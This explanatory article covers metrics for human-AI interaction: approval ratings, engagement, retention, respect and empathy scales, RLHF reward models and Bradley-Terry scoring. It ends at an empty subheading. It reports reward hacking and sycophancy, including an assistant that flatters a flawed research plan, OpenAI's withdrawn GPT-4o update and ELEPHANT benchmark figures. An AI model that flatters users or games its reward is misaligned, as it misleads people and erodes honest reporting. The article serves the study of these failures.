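# Success metrics for human-AI interaction and how they are gamed

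## What a success metric is and how it shapes an AI system

A success metric for human-AI interaction is a number for judging whether an exchange between a person and an AI system went well. Developers of assistants and companion chatbots use these metrics to train models, choose between versions and decide what to release. The usual metrics measure how respected people feel, whether they approve of the replies, how long they keep talking and how much work they get done. Any of these can rise while the user gains nothing. Gaming a metric means raising it without advancing the benefit it stands for.

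A doctoral student pastes a research plan into an assistant and asks for comments. The plan is weak because she means to interview twenty of her friends and draw conclusions about students in general. The assistant thanks her for sharing it, calls the question timely, suggests a sharper title and doesn't mention the sample. Whether the exchange went well depends on the measure. The student presses the thumbs-up button, and in a survey she would probably say the reply treated her with respect. But an experienced researcher who compares the plan before and after, without knowing which is which, finds a better title on the same bad sample, and a month later the student has twenty interviews she can't use to answer her question. A tactful reply that went straight to the sampling problem might have scored well on all four measures, so nobody can tell from the thumbs-up alone which kind of reply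 she got.

### Targets, proxies and whether a measure can be trusted

The target is what the developer or the user wants from the interaction, here a student with a sounder project. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the target. The check after a month comes closest to the target, but it is slow and expensive, and her supervisor, health and luck also affect the result. The thumbs-up arrives in a second and costs nothing, which is much of the reason developers rely on it.

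Social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. Jacobs and Wallach note that qualities such as a teacher's effectiveness cannot be observed directly. People have to infer them from what they can observe, and every such inference rests on an assumption. For example, American healthcare uses risk models to identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar past needs had very different past costs. In one model that other researchers had analysed, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected for extra care.

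Two checks help to catch such failures. One is whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives stable readings when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model based on his pupils' test results scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching may have improved a little, but surely not enough to explain that jump.

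A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Even a perfectly reliable measure can be invalid. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, so the average of a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings is very stable. But if users tend to reward compliments, the average will be wrong, and collecting more ratings won't correct it.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and split it into seven aspects, most of which translate easily into checks on the student's thumbs-up:

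- Does it look plausible as a sign of good advice? (Face validity. It does, roughly.)
- Does it cover everything that matters about good advice? (Content validity. It leaves out what happened to the plan.)
- Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same thing, such as the blind expert's score? (Convergent validity.)
- Does it also pick up something else, such as flattery? (Discriminant validity.)
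- Does it predict anything outside itself, such as whether the study worked out? (Predictive validity.)

A measure has hypothesis validity if its readings support what people already have good reason to believe about the quality being measured. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure on the world, which matter most once a developer starts to train a system on its readings.

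An earlier difficulty is defining the quality to be measured. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI often go from a loose idea to a measuring instrument without defining the concept. For example, one user might take "respect" to mean politeness and another might take it to mean honesty, so a questionnaire that doesn't define the term measures an unknown mixture of the two. Wallach and colleagues also hold that evaluators must recheck a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new setting. A thumbs-up rate that tracks usefulness on coding questions may track something else in a conversation about bereavement.

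### Assistants and social systems

What counts as success depends on what the system is for. People judge an assistant mainly by how well it helps them complete tasks. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that talks people through physical jobs over a headset. Twelve participants made tea, prepared two snacks and applied a tourniquet, doing each job with the assistant, with paper instructions and with neither. The researchers recorded whether the job succeeded, how long it took and how many steps went wrong. They also asked users to rate qualities such as the assistant's clarity and ease of use, and kept those ratings separate from the task results. This separation seems right, because a user can be satisfied with the assistant even when the tourniquet does not stop the bleeding.

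People use companion chatbots and social robots for company, so they judge them mainly by the relationship rather than by a completed task. Developers have usually approximated the quality of that relationship by engagement (how much people use a system) and retention (the share who come back within a set period). *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) proposed conversation turns per session as the success metric for social chatbots, and gave expected values of 3 to 7 turns for systems that complete tasks and 10 or more for social ones. Twelve turns would therefore count as a success in small talk but a failure when someone only wants a shop's opening hours.

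Even for a companion, a long conversation is not a reliable sign of engagement. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), a study of chatbots on Amazon's Alexa, acknowledges that a conversation can be long because the bot keeps misunderstanding and the user has to rephrase. The researchers checked a random sample of conversations and judged the effect negligible, but they still recruited over 2,000 users to rate directly how engaging their conversations had been.

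Short-term and long-term engagement can also diverge. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes how practical skills, such as completing an errand for the user, tend to reduce the number of turns at first because they finish tasks faster. The XiaoIce team expected those skills to build trust and increase engagement later, so it aimed to increase turns per session over the long run. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that among users of Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, those with the longest sessions came back for fewer sessions. This correlation doesn't show whether long chats tire people or whether a certain kind of user has one long talk and leaves. Still, designers can't assume that lengthening conversations will bring users back.

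The two kinds of system have become harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT, sold as a general assistant, for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. A developer who measures only how well such a product completes tasks misses much of what people use it for.

### Where a metric acts

A metric can affect an AI system at three points, and OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT covers all three. Training is one of these points. There, the metric acts as a reward. The model writes replies, the metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight given to each shapes the resulting model.

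Developers use metrics to test a model before launch. OpenAI runs each candidate model on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and other areas, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Developers often use another language model to grade the answers, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines the reliability and validity of these automated judges.

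Companies use metrics to evaluate products with real users. The standard method is the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the version. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

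The effect of an error depends on where the metric is used. A flawed test fails to catch a bad model, whereas a flawed reward produces one during training. If the same signal, such as a thumbs-up, is used at all three points, the later checks will miss the same problems that training missed.

### Training on a predicted rating

The usual way to turn human judgement into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good replies, and trained a language model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked different replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model,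 to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model further on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model instead of people to score each reply.

The reward model is needed because no team of contractors could rate every reply generated in training. Training therefore acts only on the reward model's prediction of what a contractor will prefer, which is different from what the contractor actually prefers and from what the user needs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the language model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The procedure worked very well within that limit. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

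Left to itself, the training would chase the reward model's score anywhere, including into places where the prediction is nonsense. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective", and lists what too much optimisation can produce: repeated text, sudden switches of language, followable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In a simplified form of Lambert's notation, training looks for the model π that maximises

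$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's reply and *r* is the reward model's score, so the first term is the average score. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the new model behaves exactly like the starting model π_ref, and it grows fast when the new model often gives replies that the starting model would almost never give.

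The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. Lambert derives the ideal solution, which shows how much β matters. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and one scores a single point higher. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives the better-scoring reply about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often, so a small β turns a slight preference of the reward model into a near-certainty. The penalty slows any movement away from the starting model, whether that movement improves the replies or only games the reward model.

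A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this in its app, which offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Chai normally generated four candidates per reply. Generating eight lengthened conversations by about 7% but doubled the computation required.

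They took their labels from what users did, and did not ask contractors for preferences either. They compared three labels: whether the user kept talking, whether the user did not ask for a replacement reply, and whether both were true. A thirty-day A/B test compared each resulting reward model with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
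|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The company wrote the paper itself and released it with some figures still blank, so the exact values warrant some caution. The retention figures have errors of about 4.5 points, so the order of the two best labels is uncertain. But the label that increased conversation length the most helped retention the least. A team that tracked only conversation length would have released the wrong model by its own commercial standard. Neither metric measures whether the conversations left anyone better off.

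### Who can game a metric

The general warning about metrics is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." "Target" here means a number that people are under pressure to hit, which is roughly the opposite of the real benefit. The adage gives no mechanism, though researchers have since tried to supply one in formal analyses of proxy failure. It also leaves open who does the gaming, and with AI systems there are three candidates.

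A model in training can game a metric without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned the score. If raters prefer longer answers, the model's answers get longer, which Lambert lists among the known problems of RLHF. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in its reward or score like this.

Developers also optimize for a metric when they choose which version of a model to ship. A team that builds twenty versions and ships the one with the highest approval rate is running best-of-N sampling on whole models, with the same risk of picking the version that best exploits the metric. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update based on good user numbers, despite some testers' doubts. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, flattering and validating users more than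 the facts or their interests warranted.

The last is the person being measured. An employee whose manager counts the tasks she closes with AI help can split one task into three. People also distort self-reports, even when no manager is watching. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more. Workers may similarly distort their answers when a survey asks how much time an assistant saved them, and if some groups do this more than others, comparisons between groups will also be inaccurate.

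## How perceived respect is measured and how it can be faked

The student with the weak research plan probably felt that the assistant treated her with respect, although it said nothing about her sample. Whether that counts as respect depends on the meaning of the word, which philosophers use for quite different things.

### What respect is

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for merit, such as a surgeon's skill. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. That fact may be her rank or expertise, but in the moral sense it is that she is a person, so everyone deserves this respect equally. An examiner who fails a thesis has little esteem for it, but she shows its author full recognition respect if she reads it closely and explains what went wrong.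 The assistant did roughly the reverse. It expressed unmerited esteem for the plan and did not treat the student as someone who could hear about a problem and fix it.

Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, propose respect as a design goal alongside fairness and safety, because a fair and safe system can still exploit or coerce its users. They collect fourteen kinds of respect from philosophy and sociology, some of which conflict. For the sociologist Erving Goffman, deference includes saving other people from embarrassment. On another account, respect means leaving people room to act for themselves. Even between people, a polite act can be disrespectful. Offering an older passenger a seat, for example, is considerate but can also imply that she can't stand.

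Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics*, argue that respect has too many senses to apply easily, so they build on recognition respect alone. They propose that a conversational system should support the user's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. For example, it shouldn't act for users without permission or keep giving them help they didn't request, and it should remember which topics upset them. These duties come partly from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others to maintain their motivation and wellbeing. They also stress that offence depends on the situation. A fitness app that announces "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" can offend the user without using a rude word.

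Whether a machine can respect anyone is disputed. Babushkina holds that a robot can only convey the attitudes of the people behind it. Alberts and colleagues answer that designers cannot fully control what a language model writes, and that users may feel disrespected whatever anyone intended. They therefore give moral weight to how users feel a system has treated them. A user survey is the natural way to measure this, but a system can score well on one by making a user feel competent about a bad plan.

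### Turning a feeling into a score

To measure a feeling, researchers first write a large pool of items, which are short statements or words for people to rate. After a few hundred people have rated them, the researchers run a factor analysis to find groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. They treat each group as a sign of one underlying quality, called a factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a close one. The researchers usually drop items that load weakly or on several factors at once, then check the reliability and validity of the remaining items.

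*Measuring felt respect for dignity in service interactions* provides the closest thing to a direct measure of perceived respect. People recall a recent encounter with a service provider and rate whether they felt treated with dignity, listened to, respected, valued and supported. In the study, 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China used these five items to rate medical professionals, financial services and police or security forces. The items formed a single scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91.

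Cronbach's alpha is the usual figure for the reliability of a questionnaire, and it measures how far the items move together. For *k* items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where σᵢ² is the variance of people's ratings on item *i*, and σ_T² is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, so alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals spread out much more and alpha approaches 1. Suppose four users rate a chatbot on three items from 1 to 7:

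| User | Listened to me | Respected me | Valued me | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. If the developer adds a compliment to every reply and each rating goes up by one point, the average total rises from 9 to 12, but the variances don't change. Alpha is therefore still 0.93, whether the ratings reflect respect or only the pleasure of a compliment.

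The evidence that the dignity scale is valid is mixed. Its scores correlate with measures of related qualities, such as happiness and self-efficacy, at between 0.1 and 0.8. Two measures share 64% of their variation at a correlation of 0.8, but only 1% at 0.1. More reassuringly, the scores did not correlate with people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

The scale was also built for human services. Items such as "Listened to my requests" are easy to apply to a chatbot, but the scale would need to be validated again, partly because people may be polite to the machine. Alberts and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people rated a computer's performance more highly in its presence than away from it. A chatbot that ends a conversation by asking whether the user felt respected may therefore get a kinder answer than a separate survey would.

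Researchers have built scales for machines too, though for qualities related to respect. In *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale*, Lin, Dinner and colleagues (2025) designed a scale to measure rapport between people and robots. They cut 67 candidate items to 27, then had 288 people each watch one of four videos, including one in which a robot insults and fights a man, and rate how far each quality was present. The ratings fell into two factors, which they named Connection and Coordination. "Respect" loaded on Connection at 0.74, alongside warmth, friendliness and liking each other.

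The final scale has 18 items and had an alpha of 0.95 when people rated a robot they had met. The dignity scale had a lower alpha, 0.91, but it has only five items, and alpha rises with the number of items. If all items vary equally, these alphas imply an average correlation between pairs of items of about 0.51 for the final scale and 0.67 for the dignity scale.

The scoring is a bigger problem for a developer interested in respect, because respect counts for only one twenty-fourth of the rapport score. It is one of twelve Connection items, whose average is then averaged with that of the six Coordination items. A user who drops her respect rating from 5 to 1 and changes nothing else lowers the score by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Because people rate how much respect was present in the interaction, a high rating may also partly reflect the human's good manners towards the robot.

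Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* to measure how empathic a system seems to its user. They interviewed 18 experts, drew 100 statements from the interviews and narrowed these to ten, such as "The system sympathized with me" and "The system understood my goals". The early pool included "The system was respectful toward me", but this was dropped before the factor analysis, in a screening for items that had lopsided ratings, fitted poorly with the rest or nearly duplicated others. "The system was patronizing" and "The system tried to manipulate me" had been dropped earlier because too few experts thought them relevant to empathy. Excluding them is reasonable for an empathy scale, but it leaves no item that directly penalises a system for patronising its users.

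The empathy scale is very reliable. Its alpha is 0.96, and the 51 people who repeated the test after twelve weeks gave almost the same scores. But participants rated systems they had seen only in animated videos, and the empathic ones followed scripts written to display empathy. The final scale also has no negatively worded items, which Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge may raise scores.

None of these three instruments has been validated as a measure of how respected people feel by an AI system. Rewording the five dignity items is probably the best place to start, but a developer would have to validate them again with people who had used the product.

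### Feeling heard, and by whom

Experimenters have directly tested whether AI can make people feel heard, which is one part of perceived respect. In a 2024 study in the journal PNAS, Yin and colleagues compared replies written by people with replies written by AI, and separately varied who the recipients believed had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises the study's results. Recipients generally found the AI's replies more supportive and responsive, but they felt more heard when they believed a person had replied, regardless of who actually had. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

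Later research has also found that the label affects ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. People rated the replies as more empathic when they were labeled as human-written, and gave lower ratings the more they suspected that the human had used AI for editing.

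*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* had three groups of about 350 people each rate medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. Empathy ratings were 0.27 standard deviations higher with the human label than with the AI label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of "human" advice would rate it higher than a randomly chosen reader of "AI" advice about 58 times in 100, so the effect is real but modest. Adding a human to the AI label didn't raise empathy ratings. The label made no difference to how understandable people found the advice, so they weren't marking the AI down on everything.

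A company can therefore raise its score for how heard users feel without improving its replies, by giving the chatbot a human name and putting the notice that it is a machine where users won't look. A company that clearly discloses that its chatbot is a machine will score lower, even though it treats users with more respect in the sense that Alberts and colleagues defend, because it tells them what they need to decide how far to rely on the chatbot.

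High ratings also don't predict what people want. When participants could choose where their empathy came from, they chose humans, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. Some of the benefit may also come just from talking. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which people who disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes felt better whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. A developer who measures mood after such a conversation could easily mistake the effect of talking for the effect of the replies.

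### Raising the score without the respect

The rapport scale's own validation study shows that nods and templated sympathy can raise a robot's scores. Lin and colleagues asked 44 visitors to a museum in Chicago to tell a small robot about a current worry in three parts. For some visitors, the robot nodded after each part and said a sympathetic sentence based on a template, for example that the decision sounded very tough. For the others, it kept still and told them to go on to the next part. The nodding robot scored 3.44 out of 5 for rapport and the still one 2.37. The gap was wider on the Connection factor, which includes respect, at 3.36 to 1.95. Visitors also thought the nodding robot was more competent.

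Lin and colleagues offer this contrast as evidence that the scale works. It is evidence, because a rapport scale that missed the contrast would be useless. But the higher-scoring robot did nothing about the visitors' worries and understood nothing they said. A hidden operator listened to them and chose the robot's lines. A chatbot that produced similar sentences without a person listening would presumably score about as well.

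Developers can train a language model to adopt the same manner. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on replies that had been rewritten to be warmer. The rewriting instructions were to show empathy with the user's specific situation, validate feelings, use an inclusive "we" and sound like a trusted friend. They were also to keep every factual detail, leave code and equations unchanged and add very little length, so the examples were meant to teach only tone. The trained models nevertheless became less reliable and more sycophantic. One possible explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing that language models learn from, so strengthening one also strengthens the other.

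This matters for respect scales because the rewriting instructions closely resemble the scales' items. A model that expresses sympathy, shows interest and validates feelings does what earns a high score on the empathy scale. If its answers also get worse, the score probably won't reflect that unless the user notices the errors.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, approach the problem from the other side and measure the replies instead of the user's feelings. They start from Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in company, and define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. A reply can do this by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge. Three of their measures compare models with people who answered the same requests. GPT-4o judges whether each reply shows the behaviour (1) or not (0), and the score for a model *m* is the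 average difference from the human replies over a set of prompts *P*:

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(s_m(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

If a model validates the user in three of four conversations and people do so in one, its score is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. That happens to be the average for validation across the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested on 3,027 open-ended requests for advice:

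| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Hedges or stays vague instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

Such gaps may do more harm when the user is in the wrong, so Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster. The models protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments did. The models were also given 3,777 statements that each contained a shaky assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and they left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases.

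The human baseline is somewhat suspect because Reddit users reward bluntness. One human comment used as a model of candour tells its target that he looks "desperate and creepy", which nobody would rate highly for respect. So comparing a chatbot with a Reddit thread measures how much more soothing the chatbot is, not how disrespectful it is.

The remaining measure, moral sycophancy, avoids this difficulty. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 quarrels in which readers had sided with the author, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. A model that applies a consistent standard, strict or lenient, should side with only one of the two. On average, the models' verdict was "not in the wrong" for both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Some of these paired verdicts may be fair, because a retelling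 can leave out the damning details, but that can hardly explain half of all pairs or such large differences between models. The figures describe models tested from March to September 2025.

The benchmark covers replies, and Cheng and colleagues didn't ask users how respected they felt. But they did check preference datasets, which pair a preferred reply with a rejected one and which developers use to train models. For requests for advice from three of these datasets, preferred replies were validating 38% of the time and indirect 58% of the time, compared with 33% and 54% for rejected replies. These differences are small and matter mainly because training can magnify a slight preference. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

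### Is honest disagreement a form of respect?

Many people would say that the student's assistant would have respected her more by disagreeing, even if her feeling of being respected is worth something in itself. In the Kantian tradition, respecting people means treating them as rational agents who can weigh reasons and choose for themselves, and people can't weigh a problem they haven't heard about. Alberts and colleagues accordingly include, under competence, a duty to tell users clearly about anything relevant to their choices. They also draw on the philosopher Adam Cureton's work on disabled adults, who often find that others treat them like children and praise them insincerely for mediocre achievements. Such flattery is condescending because the flatterer has decided that the other person can't take the truth.

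The reply is that people who feel belittled stop listening, so honesty no longer helps them. This claim has some support. Self-determination theory predicts that people whose sense of competence suffers will be less willing to engage, and supporters of person-centred care, an approach to healthcare that treats patients as equals, warn that judgmental and critical treatment harms patients' wellbeing and sense of identity. This evidence comes from clinics, classrooms and similar settings, but it probably carries over to chatbots because people readily respond to machines as if they were social beings.

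But the reply is only about how the assistant should phrase criticism. It is a good reason to write "your friends will probably think alike, so here is a way to find strangers" instead of "this sample is worthless", but not to leave out the problem with the sample. Leaving out criticism can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues point to separate experiments in which validation from a model left people less willing to apologise to others.

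It is hard to tell where softening a criticism becomes omitting it. *ELEPHANT* counts hedging as sycophantic, but hedging may be what makes a criticism bearable, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that indirectness is ordinary politeness in some cultures. A sensible test is whether the user could state the problem in her own words afterwards, in which case the tact did no harm.

It also matters whether the user asked for feedback. The student wanted comments on her plan. But one of the statements in *ELEPHANT* is "I still believe he was my soulmate", and the benchmark treats a reply warning that people often romanticise the idea of soulmates as better than one that accepts the feeling. It is hard to see what a grieving person gains from the correction. Alberts and colleagues hold that a system should wait until users request extra help, which is another reason not to offer it.

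An honest and respectful assistant needs judgement about when to affirm and when to object, which the models Cheng and colleagues tested mostly lacked. When the researchers instructed the models to be less validating, they stopped affirming anyone, even where affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" to the instruction didn't solve the problem, because the models then tended to apply the instruction either to nearly every request or to almost none.

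## How user approval becomes a training signal

Developers can't survey people after every reply, so they mostly infer approval from what people do. Contractors are paid to pick the better of two replies, following instructions. A user who sees a single reply and likes it may press the thumbs-up button. Other users show approval, or seem to, when they send another message or open the app again the following week.

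| Signal | Who gives it | How common it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | Usually a paid rater | As common as the developer's budget allows | Whether either reply is any good, and which one the real user would have chosen |
| Thumb or emoji | A user who decides to react | Rare: about one Meta AI reply in 1,000 gets a heart | The opinion of everyone who doesn't react |
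| Another message | Any user, usually without meaning it as feedback | A yes or no for every reply | Why the user went on or stopped |
| Return to the app | Any user | One yes or no per user per period | Which reply, if any, brought the user back |

### What each signal records

Paid raters give a developer the most control, because the developer can train them and have them compare two replies to the same prompt. But they often judge conversations that aren't their own. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improves the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some of its raters chat with a character themselves, while others read a stranger's conversation and rank possible replies by how engaging they are, so they have to guess what would interest that person.

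Raters also disagree a lot. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of replies and trained a model to predict their choices. Training barely improved its accuracy at predicting one randomly chosen rater, from 59% to 60% at best, but accuracy rose from 67% to 71% on the pairs where all three raters agreed. So individual choices are noisy, but a model can still find a shared preference in many of them.

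Developers lose some information through the way they ask for feedback. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) note that people are poor at absolute ratings because their idea of a "4 out of 5" drifts as they go along. Choosing between two options is easier, but a forced choice hides indifference and "I don't know", and it can produce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. After testing six interfaces on 360 people, Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank several options at once and show how far apart they are.

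Thumbs and emoji come from the people the product is for, and they cost the developer nothing. But users of Meta's characters often left an early clarifying question unrated, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on those thumbs therefore favours wordy answers over clarifying questions. The student with the weak sample needed a question ("who will you interview, and why them?"), but it would probably have received no thumbs-up.

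Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. They also found that the ratio of positive to negative thumbs differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict a thumb fairly well from the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply.

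Every reply can be labeled by whether the user continues the conversation. Meta's character team labels a reply positive if the user writes again within ten minutes. This avoids relying on the users who choose to react, but the label is as ambiguous as the length of a conversation. Users may stop because they are bored, have their answer, or have to leave.

User retention is closer to what a company wants, and perhaps to what users want too. But a person who returns after a week may have read fifty replies, and the label doesn't show which of them mattered. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Developers therefore look for a quick signal that correlates with retention and train on that.

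### From choices to scores

Training needs a number for each reply, and a choice gives only a winner and a loser. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score *r* and ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

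If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If C scores 0, B scores 1.1 and A scores 2.2. The formula then predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or 90 wins in 100, although nobody has compared them. This is useful when there are too many replies to compare every pair. The formula also assumes that preferences are never circular. If raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its charm, no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

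To train a reward model on such choices, a developer penalises it for each one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen reply one point lower, so training corrects the model much more strongly in the second case.

Only the gap between scores matters in this formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score doesn't measure whether a reply is good in absolute terms. If two replies to the student's plan both ignore her sample, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to give similar replies higher scores.

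Scores for different prompts aren't comparable either, which caused a problem when Meta's character team looked for hard prompts to train on. The team picked the prompts whose replies had the lowest average score. But replies in long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic prompts appeared at four times their normal share. The team switched to picking prompts whose replies varied most in score.

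A heart or a thumb applies to a single reply, with no rejected alternative, so developers usually train a classifier to predict whether the reaction will occur. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses without pairs. They took a public set of paired choices, discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well hearts would work, because the labels came from people who had deliberately compared two replies, which someone tapping a heart has not done.

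### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on the hearts that users gave it. They argue that ordinary RLHF fits a model to preferences that researchers define in guidelines and expert annotators apply, while real users have other goals, circumstances and values. They say the developer of a product used at massive scale should aim to serve its users rather than satisfy an annotator.

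A contractor can judge whether a recipe is clear but not whether it suited the family that cooked it, so feedback from users can add information. But heart reactions don't represent users evenly. They come only from people who hold a finger on a message and pick the emoji, and they cluster in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who uses the assistant for tax questions and never reacts adds nothing to the signal. Han and colleagues say that a heart is a practical proxy and that they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

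The researchers chose hearts because there were enough of them to train on, their meaning was clear and they correlated with retention. They admit that the search for a signal often begins with "vibes". They measured retention by whether new users were active 8 to 14 days after their first day, and controlled for differences such as how many prompts people had sent on that first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

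These effects are small. If 30% of users would have returned anyway, 8% higher odds raises that to about 31.6%, and a rise of ten points means one more heart for every ten replies. The link is also only a correlation. People who already like chatting to an AI may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case a model that elicits more hearts won't make users more likely to return.

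#### The classifier

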